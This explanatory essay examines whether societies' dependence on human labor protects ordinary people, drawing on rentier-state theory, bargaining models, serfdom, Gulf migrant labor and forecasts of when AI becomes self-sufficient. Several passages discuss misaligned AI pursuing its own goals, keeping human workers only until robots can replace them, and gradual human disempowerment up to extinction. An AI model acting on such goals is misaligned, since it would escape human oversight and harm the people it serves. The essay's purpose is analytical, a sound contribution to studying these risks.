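# Does AI's dependence on human labor give people bargaining power, and what happens when it ends?

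## The argument that being needed protects people

Governments and firms need people to work, pay taxes, fight and keep records. According to an old idea in political economy, this need gives ordinary people some power over those who rule and employ them, and elections and public schools depend on it more than most voters notice. Since 2025, a number of writers have applied this idea to artificial intelligence (AI). If AI software comes to do most mental work and robots most physical work, governments and firms will need people less, and ordinary people may lose power as a result.

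These writers often compare the future to an oil state. A government that sells oil abroad can pay its soldiers and clerks without needing much from its people, and many scholars think such governments listen to their people less. Others doubt the comparison, and some doubt that being needed has ever protected people.

Dependence, bargaining power and accountability need separate definitions because a ruler can depend heavily on people and still give them no say. A government or firm depends on people when it would lose much of what it wants if they stopped working for it. People have bargaining power when they can get better terms because their refusal to cooperate would hurt the other side more than granting those terms. Those who hold power are accountable when people can make them explain their actions and can punish or remove them.

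### Whose dependence?

Discussions of AI and labor often run together two different needs.

AI systems depend on people to build data centers, make chips, generate power and replace broken equipment. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho noted in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that, at the start of 2025, one company in Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's advanced processors and a single Dutch firm built the most advanced machines for printing them. An AI system with goals of its own would have a reason to keep the people who do this work alive and on the job, at least until machines could maintain and copy themselves.

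The operators of AI systems (the firms, governments or groups that own or direct them) need people for other things. Companies need staff and customers, treasuries need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers who obey and officials who carry out decisions.

Governments could stop needing most of their citizens long before AI systems stop needing human labor. Suppose a government automates its police, its offices and most of its economy while ten thousand technicians still keep the data centers running. The AI systems still depend on those technicians, but almost everyone else has nothing left to withhold. Oil states already look a little like this. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi estimated that no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labor force in the Arab oil states produced and distributed the oil wealth. Those workers may be able to bargain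 hard for themselves, but they won't necessarily do so for the rest of the labor force.

### The five premises

The argument about operators has five premises. Authors rarely lay them out in a row, but the conclusion needs all of them.

1. Governments and firms depend on ordinary people's labor, and on the taxes and spending that come out of their earnings.
2. This dependence gives people bargaining power.
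3. That bargaining power is a main reason why governments and other institutions answer to ordinary people.
4. AI can end the dependence.
5. Once the dependence ends, and unless people find another source of leverage, accountability decays.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check, using payrolls, tax receipts and the record of soldiers and officials who refused an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of US gross domestic product (GDP) that goes to pay for labor at around 60 percent, a figure that has barely changed in over a century. Consumer spending is around 70 percent of GDP, and consumers can spend mainly because they earn.

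Premise 2 is a separate claim from premise 1, as an example from Carvalho shows. Feudal lords specialized in violence and could not grow their own food, so they depended on peasant labor. Yet Carvalho describes the feudal economy as a system of labor coercion. The peasants got protection and some customary obligations in return for their work, but no vote. Assessing premise 2 therefore requires evidence about when people are in a position to refuse work: the history of strikes, serfdom and slavery, and how easily employers can replace workers.

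Premise 3, that this leverage made institutions answerable, is a historical claim that is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for work, taxes and military service. Carvalho draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest. These explanations differ because people can revolt whether or not anyone needs their labor. Carvalho connects them by noting that unrest also stopped the factories, but someone defending premise 3 has to establish how much the elites feared for their factories and how much for their lives. The best available evidence comes from comparing governments funded by taxes with governments funded by oil.

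According to both papers, AI could also weaken the threat of revolt, through surveillance and automated policing. If so, people would lose two sources of leverage at about the same time.

Premise 4 is a forecast. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the workers they displaced moved on to others. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei expects AI to be "a general labor substitute for humans", good at the new jobs as well as the old ones. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and is well placed to see what the systems can do, but a forecast about the whole economy also needs evidence from robotics, from the supply chains behind chips and power, and from what firms do with their staff. Even if AI can replace human workers, it doesn't follow that it will. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will drive the replacement, because firms and states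 that insist on keeping humans in the work lose ground to those that don't.

Premise 5 has a condition attached, because people without jobs could still vote, sue and own shares. These rights may become easy to take away, though, once the people who hold them have nothing a ruler needs. How serious this is depends on how much of today's accountability rests on being needed and how much on law, habit and belief, which is hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues write that the pressure that comes from needing people is hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence". Oil states are the closest thing to a test, and the most useful among them are those whose governments looked after their people anyway. The other important evidence is the record of safeguards, meaning rules, institutions or distributions of assets designed to protect people against the powerful.

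### From Iranian oil to AI

The oil comparison relies on the economic concept of rent, which is income from owning or controlling something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. Beblawi takes the idea from Adam Smith, who wrote that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from high prices. When the price of oil doubles, for example, the owner of a well gets richer without doing anything more.

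A rentier state lives largely on rents from abroad, usually from oil, and little on taxes from its own people. The theory goes back to a 1970 essay by Hossein Mahdavy. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, a survey of the field by the political scientists Smith and Waldner, notes that the essay appeared in a fairly obscure volume on Middle Eastern economic history and dealt mostly with Iran's industrial development. Mahdavy remarked only at the end that a government with this kind of income can grow without taxing its citizens. That makes it independent of them, and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

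Over the next two decades, other scholars built a theory on that remark. Among them, Delacroix, Anderson, Luciani and Beblawi helped turn the old demand for "no taxation without representation" into "no representation without taxation". Beblawi also defined the rentier state more strictly, as one where rents predominate in the economy and come from outside it, only a few people take part in generating them, and the government is their main recipient. The Arab oil states of the time easily met this definition, with oil providing more than 90 percent of government revenue and at least 95 percent of exports.

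The theory's condition that the rent come from abroad matters when applying it to AI. Beblawi included the condition because rent paid at home depends on a productive domestic economy, so a country living on such rent still needs producers. Income from AI services sold abroad would be much like oil income, but income from those sold at home would be like it only if the customers no longer needed workers either.

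Research on the resource curse, the disputed claim that resource wealth harms a country, grew partly out of work on the rentier state. The political version of the claim holds that such wealth, and oil above all, weakens democracy and accountability. Smith and Waldner show that scholars have meant several things by this: that oil makes governments less democratic, that it helps existing autocracies survive, or that it stabilizes whatever regime is in place. The early studies of the Middle East dealt with countries that had long been autocracies, and did not claim that oil had made them so. The AI argument needs the most demanding version, in which a working democracy decays after its government stops needing people, and evidence that oil money keeps a monarch on the throne does not show that this happens. Smith and Waldner conclude that the political curse, insofar as it exists, is overwhelmingly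 confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

In January 2025 two papers applied this argument to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want for two reasons. People influence them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems also depend on human labor and thought, so they break down if they stray too far from what humans need. Both controls weaken if AI replaces the humans. This can happen without any AI system plotting it, because firms and governments adopt AI to save money or keep up with rivals. Losses of human influence in one area then spread to others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers spend the profits on lobbying. In the milder outcome people stay comfortable but have less and less say in how society is run. In the worse one they can no longer secure food or basic freedoms,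 which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in human extinction.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic reply, agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that AI could remove this constraint. But it argues that the paths to disempowerment still depend on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. If that is right, obedient AI systems would leave some humans in charge, and it would matter which ones.

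In "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI", Carvalho warns that owners of capital, skilled professionals and laborers have needed one another throughout history, and that AI with humanoid robots could end that. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells the cars, spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, and pays tax along the way. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots and have them grow its food on the family land. With no wages or sales, the state would have nothing to tax. A class of such families would have no material interest in the health or skills of the population, and no incentive to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, a very bad outcome worth guarding against even if it is unlikely. It could happen even if AI were not dominated by a handful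 of companies.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's 2025 essays on the "intelligence curse" follow the oil literature most closely. They argue that states and firms invest in people because people pay them back in taxes and profits, or can threaten their hold on power. A state that gets its income from AI earns no such return on a school, so it has less reason to build one, even if nobody in the government wishes the pupils harm.

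The three accounts predict different things. Kulveit and colleagues expect humans as a group to lose influence over whole systems, so that even politicians and the rich may be unable to steer them. Carvalho expects a small human elite to gain what everyone else loses. Drago and Laine argue that whoever has power loses the incentive to invest in ordinary people, which could happen under many kinds of ruler. These differences affect which remedies would work. A state strong enough to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income would address much of what Carvalho fears. Kulveit and colleagues think it would only shift the problem to the state, since people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Drago and Laine's reasoning implies that this government would have little incentive to keep paying.

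The idea has since spread well beyond its first readers. Amodei writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that need disappears. In October 2026, CBS News introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

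### Where the critics disagree

Critics of the argument reject different premises. Some reject premise 4 and argue that people will stay needed because AI will spread slowly, because physical work and the human touch will remain, or because trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at everything. Amodei considers these objections and doubts that they will be enough. Others reject premise 5 and argue that institutions can last even when people are no longer needed. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) credits property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government with bringing societies through the Industrial Revolution and every technological upheaval since, though employers and treasuries needed workers throughout. Still others reject premise 2 and argue that being needed never protected people by itself. The citizens of ancient Athens had time for politics and philosophy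 because slaves did the work, but needing the slaves did not make the citizens accountable to them.

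## When being needed gives people bargaining power, and when it does not

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine treat being needed as enough to give people power. Leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people", they write, so citizens can remove leaders who fail them. Their business example is a firm that pays talented staff well because it needs them. But the example depends on those staff also being able to join a rival or start their own company. Need alone can't explain their high pay, since feudal lords needed their peasants too and could still force them to work.

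### The arithmetic of a bargain

Economists often analyze such cases with a model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two sides can produce something together and must agree how to share it. Each has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Nash showed that, under a few assumptions about what a reasonable agreement looks like, the two sides choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. When they are sharing money and neither is the stronger bargainer, each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus. The surplus is what remains of the joint output after subtracting both fallbacks. If the output is Y, the workers' fallback is w and the operator's fallback is v, then

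workers' share = w + ½(Y − w − v)

Suppose an operator and its workers produce 100 together. If the workers leave, they can earn 10 by other means, while the operator earns 0 because its plant is idle. The surplus from working together is therefore 90, and if the two sides split it equally, the workers get 10 plus 45, or 55.

Now suppose the operator buys machines that could earn it 80 with no workers at all. The workers still add to output, but the surplus shrinks to 10 and they get only 15. Having the machines available is enough to bring wages down, even if the operator never switches them on. Once the operator's fallback reaches 90, there is no surplus left, and above 90 it does better by hiring nobody.

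Coercion works by lowering the workers' fallback. Suppose the operator has no machines but can jail, beat or deport anyone who refuses to work, so refusing leaves the workers with minus 30. The surplus is now 130, and the workers get minus 30 plus half of that, or 35. The operator's share has risen from 45 to 65, and it would lose all of that if the workers stopped, so it depends on them more than before even though it pays them less.

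| Situation | Workers' fallback | Operator's fallback | Workers get | Operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers can walk away | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Machines could do most of the work | 10 | 80 | 15 | 85 |
| Operator punishes refusal | −30 | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| Workers have savings or land | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The even split of the surplus is an assumption, and it often fails. Workers who will run out of food before the operator runs out of cash have to settle quickly. If this cuts their share of the surplus to 30 percent, they get 37 in the first situation instead of 55. The example also leaves out the cost of punishment, such as paying for guards and prisons.

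### One worker and the whole workforce

The figure of 55 depends on the workers bargaining together. Suppose a hundred workers each produce 1 and could each get 0.1 elsewhere, and other people are waiting to take their jobs for 0.1. If one worker refuses to work, the operator loses only the cost of hiring and training a substitute, say 0.02. That cost is the entire surplus to be split between the operator and the worker, so the worker gets 0.1 plus half of 0.02, or 0.11. The hundred workers therefore get 11 in total if they bargain one at a time, compared with 55 if they bargain together.

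An operator may therefore need its workforce without needing any particular worker. A forecast that AI will still depend on humans could be right for decades even if hardly any individual could use that dependence to get better terms.

Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they have some other way to live when they refuse to work. They must also refuse together, or others will take their places, and they must be able to hold out longer than the other side. Punishing them must be hard, or at least expensive. In many historical cases, the need for labor was enormous but one or more of these conditions was missing.

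### Scarce labor after the plagues

The Black Death of 1346 to 1353 killed so many people that labor became scarce across much of Europe. Serfdom declined in the west. One school of historians argues that this happened because lords had to compete for the surviving peasants, who could demand better terms if they had somewhere else to go.

The economist Evsey Domar argued almost the opposite in 1970. Where land is plentiful and workers are few, free workers can command wages so high that landowners have little left, so landowners have a great deal to gain from tying workers down by force. Domar therefore expected to find "a positive statistical correlation between free land and serfdom (or slavery)" (quoted in Acemoglu 2020, *Political Economy Lecture 3*). Eastern Europe fits this account, since serfdom there tightened in the centuries after the plague.

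In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner pointed out that similar population losses had accompanied more freedom for peasants in western Europe and less in eastern Europe, so labor scarcity could not be the whole explanation. He attributed much of the difference to class power, including how well peasant villages had organized against their lords.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which either outcome is possible. An employer decides how much coercion, or "guns", to buy. The term also covers friendly courts, strikebreakers and the confiscation of workers' identity papers. A worker who refuses the job gets whatever is available elsewhere, minus the harm done by the guns. As in the earlier example, refusal is punished, but here the employer has to pay for the punishment.

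In this model, scarce labor has two opposing effects on coercion. Fewer workers produce less, so the price of the product rises. Each worker's effort is then worth more, which gives the employer more reason to use force to get it. But scarcity also raises what workers could earn elsewhere, for example in a town. It is harder to force effort from workers with good alternatives, so employers gain less by coercing them. Coercion increases only if scarcity raises the price of the product by more than it improves the workers' alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in eastern Europe the fall in population raised the price of grain more than it improved the prospects of a runaway serf. Western Europe had larger and freer towns where workers could go.

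From the sixteenth century, written contracts in Estonia recorded how many days of forced labor each serf household owed its lord. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, collected thousands of these records and compared manors before and after three plagues. A plague could empty one manor and barely touch its neighbor, and Raster found that roads, soils, population density and other local conditions did not predict which manors in a county would suffer. This makes it easier to attribute later differences between manors to the loss of workers.

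Manors that lost more people later demanded more work from the survivors. The plague of 1710 to 1712 killed about 57 percent of the population. Raster's estimates imply that a manor one standard deviation higher in labor scarcity demanded roughly two to five more days of forced labor a week per *haken* (about six hectares), compared with an average of around 27. A typical household farmed half a *haken* and sent several people. The two earlier plagues had a similar effect, but of well under a day.

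The increase was larger where serfs had fewer alternatives. Lords of German descent controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways, and most serfs were ethnic Estonians, whom the lords could easily identify. When abolition in 1816 and 1819 made it legal to move, forced labor remained as a kind of rent, but former serfs could look for a landlord who required less work. Those who moved went to manors where they owed, on average, 2.28 fewer days a week per *haken*.

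Raster studied a country where serfdom was already in place, so the results can't show what freed peasants in the west. The explanation that credits western towns is plausible but rests on weaker evidence. The Estonian result is still enough to weaken premise 2, the claim that being needed gives people bargaining power, because each surviving serf had become more valuable to the lord, and the lord responded by taking more.

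### Why valuable workers can fare worse

Plantation slavery is the extreme case. Europeans brought enslaved people to the Caribbean after the islands' populations had collapsed, and slavery was the basis of the plantation economy in the US South. Planters had no sugar or cotton to sell without enslaved workers, yet those workers could not use this dependence to bargain for their freedom. They could not legally leave, and the law allowed planters to punish refusal with violence.

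In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, greater dependence on workers can even leave them worse off. An employer can encourage hard work by rewarding workers when output is high, but hard work makes output high more often, so the employer has to pay the rewards more often. Coercion lets the employer get the same effort without paying those rewards. Employers with more productive land or equipment therefore have more to gain from coercion, and their workers end up worse off. In an ordinary labor market, workers are usually better off at a more productive firm because they receive some of the extra profit.

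How much coercion employers use also depends on what it costs them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume this cost depends mainly on institutions, regulations and technology, for example on whether slavery is legal. Cheap surveillance would lower the cost.

The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that force works well for heavy, simple labor but badly for work that needs care. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that coerced workers have little reason to learn skills that are useful only to their current employer, since being more productive there brings them more coercion. So an operator who depends on a few skilled technicians may have to treat them well. People whose remaining job was to carry, clean and dig would have worse prospects.

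### Migrant workers in the Gulf

The six Gulf monarchies depend on foreign labor. In 2024, foreigners made up 99.4 percent of private-sector workers in Qatar, 95.8 percent in Kuwait and 79.7 percent in Saudi Arabia, according to official figures collected in GLMM's *GCC*, a table from a Gulf migration research program. If these workers all stopped working, most private business would stop too.

Their position is weak because of how Gulf states admit them. Under the sponsorship system, or *kafala*, a worker's right to live in the country depends on a particular employer. Before 2011, a migrant in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) needed a certificate from the old employer to change jobs, even after the contract had run out. Without one, the worker had to renew the contract or leave the country for at least six months. Employers could also recruit replacements from South Asia, where wages were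 far lower.

In January 2011 the UAE dropped the certificate requirement for workers whose contracts had ended. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, matched government contract records with payroll data to measure the effect. Standard contracts lasted three years, so when a worker's contract ended had little to do with the reform, and they could compare otherwise similar workers whose contracts ended before and after it. Real earnings after a contract ended rose by more than 10 percent. They estimate that firms had been paying workers about 56 percent of what an additional worker adds to output, and that the reform raised this to as much as 73 percent.

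The monthly rate at which workers changed employers at the end of a contract more than doubled, but it stayed below 1 percent. So most of the workers who gained stayed with their employer, since being able to leave was enough to improve their terms. They gained because they had a better fallback, not because firms needed them more. This was true only for workers already in the country. Firms hired fewer new migrants and lowered their starting pay.

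That last effect is part of the case for the old system. The economist Glen Weyl, whose argument Naidu and colleagues cite, defends the Gulf restrictions because migrants earn so much more there than at home. On this view, a country that gives migrants more rights will admit fewer of them, and the people who lose most are those still waiting to come. This is a serious argument about welfare, but even if it is right, the migrants have little bargaining power. They come because the job is better than their options at home, and the employer keeps most of the surplus.

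Acting together is harder still. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026), unions in the region are banned, closed to migrants or so restricted that they can do little, and strikers risk arrest, detention and deportation. During the regional war in 2026, workers in several Gulf states said police were checking people's phones at random. A restaurant worker in Kuwait who earned 150 dinars a month said people caught with footage of attacks had faced fines of up to 1,000 dinars. Phone checks like these also make it riskier to organize over wages.

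Strikes happen anyway, and a few succeed. Migrant Rights' *Labor Strikes in the GCC* (2014) records that two thousand garment workers in Bahrain won a small raise. In Dubai, where the law bans industrial action, delivery riders got the food company Deliveroo to halt a planned pay cut, according to Editorji's *Here is why food delivery drivers in Dubai have stopped work*. Deliveroo could not stockpile hot meals, which may have helped the riders. In Qatar, about 60 men blocked a Doha highway over wages that, by one rights group's account, their employer had not paid for close to six months. But the authorities arrested protesters and deported some of them, the British newspaper the Morning Star reported.

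Recent Gulf reforms have also mostly benefited foreign investors and white-collar workers, who are harder to replace and have other countries to choose from, according to the Migration Policy Institute, a research group in Washington. In June 2025 Saudi Arabia announced that it would abolish sponsorship. ADHRB's *Saudi Arabia Announces the Abolition of the Kafala System* (2025) describes earlier promises of this kind that changed nothing. In April 2026 United Nations experts were still urging the kingdom to abolish the system in practice, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Experts Sound Alarm Over Saudi Arabia's Abusive Labor Governance System* (2026).

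### Coal miners and oil workers

The Gulf's migrants lack legal protection. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon democracy* (2009) that workers' power also depends on the physical layout of their industry.

By the late nineteenth century, factories, trains and cities in the industrial countries ran on coal, which came from a few large fields and traveled along a few railways and canals. Miners, railwaymen and dockers worked at key points along the way and could cut off the supply. Miners also had unusual freedom on the job. They worked in pairs underground, out of sight of any manager, and usually decided where to cut. Between 1881 and 1905, coal miners in the United States struck at about three times the average rate for major industries, and their strikes lasted much longer.

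After a wave of coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II gave up Bismarck's hard line on social policy and backed labor reforms. In March 1890, about 260,000 mine workers in England and Wales stopped work, and newspapers warned that northern factories were about to run out of fuel. Mitchell argues that this threat helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept the welfare state and votes for all. If that is right, it supports premise 2 and also premise 3, the claim that workers' leverage made governments answerable.

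In Mitchell's account, oil gave workers less bargaining power than coal. Oil rises under its own pressure, so producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railwaymen. Tankers can change course at sea, so when a strike closes one oilfield, the buyer can get oil from another. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk and the oil network to an electrical grid, in which the current can take another path.

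After the Second World War, American planners helped western Europe switch from coal to oil, and Mitchell writes that one of their reasons was to weaken the miners. In Nash's terms, they were paying to improve the employers' fallback. Anyone who relies on being hard to replace faces the same problem, because every successful strike gives employers a reason to invest in replacements.

Mitchell's critics think he overstates the importance of pipes and railways. In *Book Review* (2013), the geographer Mazen Labban discusses the book that grew out of Mitchell's article and accuses him of choosing his strikes selectively. Mitchell gives little weight to the American oil strikes of 1945 and 1946, for example, and the book leaves out the Mexican strikes of the 1930s that ended with the nationalization of the industry. Labban also sees a contradiction in Mitchell's claims that oil networks were hard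 for workers to shut down and that governments could use them to cut off supplies. If governments could stop the oil, its physical properties can't be what prevented workers from doing so. Labban argues instead that coal miners won because they had unions, parties, newspapers and a shared political cause, all of which Mitchell plays down.

The Iranian revolution is the hardest case for Mitchell. In *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019), the historian Peyman Jafari argues that the oil strikes of 1978 and 1979 were so large and so central to the revolution that they count against the idea that oil prevents workers from mobilizing. Yet the strikers never built an independent organization. Jafari concludes that any explanation of what they could and couldn't do must include ideas and organization as well as technology.

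One of Mitchell's own examples suggests how the two accounts fit together. In 1948 striking oil workers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations and stood where the pipeline from Kirkuk split in two. The strikers held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded the site with machine guns and cut off their food. They then set out to march to Baghdad, but the police trapped them on the way. The station was such a good choke point that a small group could do great damage by holding it, but the strikers still needed food and protection from the police.

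Coal miners no longer have the same bargaining power either. Energy Humanities' *Carbon Democracy*, a later comment on Mitchell's book, asks what choke points remain in an age of surface mines and mile-long coal trains.

### Power without work

Pensioners in rich democracies are in nearly the opposite position to the Gulf's migrants. Few of them do paid work, and most employers would manage if they all stopped. Politicians still fear them, because they vote in large numbers. Since the early 2010s, British governments have had a rule, known as the triple lock, that raises the state pension each year by the rise in prices, the rise in wages or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. Both main parties have kept it, apart from a one-year suspension of the link to wages. Pensioners got this without threatening to withhold their labor, since they can withhold votes that a party needs to govern.

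This is good evidence that people can have political power without being economically useful. But the example has limits, because state pensions come largely out of taxes on people who do work. Many of those workers have elderly parents, and nearly all expect to be old one day. Voters also tend to see a pension as earned over a working life, and a twenty-year-old whom no employer has ever needed could not make that claim.

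Votes give people power only while officials count them honestly and the losers leave office. Pensioners can rely on this in countries where most adults still have jobs, pay taxes and could halt the economy if someone canceled an election. Nobody has yet seen whether the vote would be as safe in a country where almost everyone, like the pensioners, had no job.

So premise 2 is true only under further conditions. The operator's need for workers determines how much there is to bargain over: 90 in the first example, 10 once the machines arrive, and nothing when the machines are good enough. How much of that workers get depends on whether they can leave, organize, hold out and stay out of jail. Laws and unions can help workers do these things, but they can't create a surplus to bargain over when the operator doesn't need workers. Workers could also lose their leverage well before AI does their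 jobs, if the operator can credibly threaten to replace them or if it becomes cheaper to watch and punish people whose work is still essential.

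## How long AI systems will need human hands, and whether the need restrains them

An operator can credibly threaten to replace its workers only if machines could do their jobs. Much of the work that keeps AI running still requires people, who mine the quartz for chips, tend the equipment that prints them and repair the power lines that feed the data centers. How long this lasts affects their bargaining power. It may also affect everyone else's safety, because some researchers fear that AI systems will come to pursue their own goals against human wishes, and even such a system would need someone to fix its servers.

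### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone to replace vague talk of human-level AI. She calls AI self-sufficient if it has enough machines and infrastructure to keep copying itself indefinitely even if "every human being suddenly dropped dead".

Meeting this definition depends on what companies have actually automated, as well as on what AI systems are able to do. An AI system might know how to run every power station on Earth while people still ran them all. If those people died, the grid could fail before the system had built enough robots to keep it running. Cotra doubts that regulation or habit would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years, since AI companies and chip makers would race to automate whatever they could.

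To keep running without people, AI systems would need robots to inspect, repair and eventually replace everything they run on, since power equipment fails and buildings decay. Growing would be harder. At first the systems could make their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would need more chips. That means digging very pure quartz out of specialized mines, turning it into silicon wafers and etching the wafers with lithography machines, which print circuits using light. The new chips would also need buildings and power stations. The robots would wear out too, so other robots would have to run the robot factories and the plants that supply them. Over longer periods, the systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids.

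One missing link anywhere in this chain would leave AI dependent on people.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. Cotra and Lee discuss why they disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk.

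They disagree less about software than you would expect from the numbers. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years. His doubts are mostly about bodies, and he starts with the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can grip an egg-like object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot's touch because they have no sensors that could record what a hand feels. Others answer that robots can compensate with different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar because their cameras are worse than eyes. Cotra suspects that poor software holds back today's robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better software could suddenly make the robots already in warehouses and labs useful.

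Lee worries about repair at least as much as dexterity. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need fixing after a few days. Six years before the conversation, Lee wrote about small sidewalk robots that delivered lunches at a Virginia university. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but he suspects the cost of keeping them running was part of the reason.

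AI systems may also need people for their tacit knowledge, the know-how that manuals leave out. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to work out what is missing by reading and experimenting. If companies do train AI this way, the technicians' knowledge gives them leverage only until the AI has learned it.

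Lee questions whether automating a chip plant would be very profitable, since it would save some salaries but the machines might not print chips any faster. Collier and Cotra reply that the profit would come from building more plants. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can't keep up with the demand Cotra expects, and companies trying to build plants in the United States struggle to find trained staff. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable, but says the bottleneck may be expertise that nobody has managed to write down. The incentive to automate is also weaker for the thousands of unglamorous suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that work without anyone having to automate each trade separately.

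Lee's best argument is about the last 1 percent of each job. In most factories it is cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay a person to bring it the parts. Someone also has to be on site to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a building or free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile. Lee says that Waymo's robotaxi software already handled 99 percent of situations ten years ago, but that reaching 99.99 percent took much longer than anyone could predict. For AI to be self-sufficient, the last 1 percent must be automated in every trade at once, and firms may have little reason to pay for that when they can get rich by automating the other 99 percent.

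Lee's examples, however, come from a period when human engineers did nearly all the research, while Cotra is forecasting a period when AI does much of it. She also allows for a stranger possibility, that very advanced AI could design tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, so the clumsiness of robot hands would no longer matter. Lee thinks such technology would take decades to develop, and nobody has evidence that would settle the disagreement.

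### Robots in late 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. Shipments rose rapidly in 2026, which counts against his forecast. Manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and the firm expected more than 50,000 for the full year, about three times the 2025 figure. The count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). These counts are uncertain, since 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who said that China alone shipped over 40,000 in the first half.

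Most of these robots weren't doing the jobs that AI needs done. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing, together about 4,000 machines worldwide in six months.

Robots' hands and durability are also still problems. The Chinese business journalist 胡 (2026) reported in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* that Tesla started a production line for its Optimus humanoid in October 2026, with a planned capacity of a million a year. But Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, put off deliveries to customers until late 2027. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) attributes the delay to hands, durability and AI, and adds that rivals XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same obstacles. In December, Musk told shareholders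 to expect a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Lee talks of needing 100 million to a billion robots. The research firm Omdia forecasts shipments of about 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). If shipments grew at a steady rate from 50,000 in 2026 to that level, they would total only about 7 million robots by the end of 2035. If they doubled every year instead, the total would be about 51 million. Forecasts in this field have recently been too low. Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 figure for China from 28,000 to 50,000.

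Totals like these mean little unless the robots last. In the doubling scenario, factories would make about 26 million robots in 2035. If each one broke beyond repair after a week, only about half a million would be working at any moment.

### From human hands to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a feedback loop in which robots, once they are good enough, build factories that build more robots. It divides the process into three stages.

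In the first, AI has overtaken people at mental work but has few good robots, so it directs human manual workers. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions might bring ordinary workers close to the output of the best, roughly doubling production. Better-run organizations might triple it, which is roughly the lead that top firms have over average ones. It might double again as office workers who lose their jobs take up manual work. The combined gain is a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds down. Each factor is a guess, and multiplying them assumes that poorly run firms and poorly performing workers are separate problems, although bad management is one reason workers produce little.

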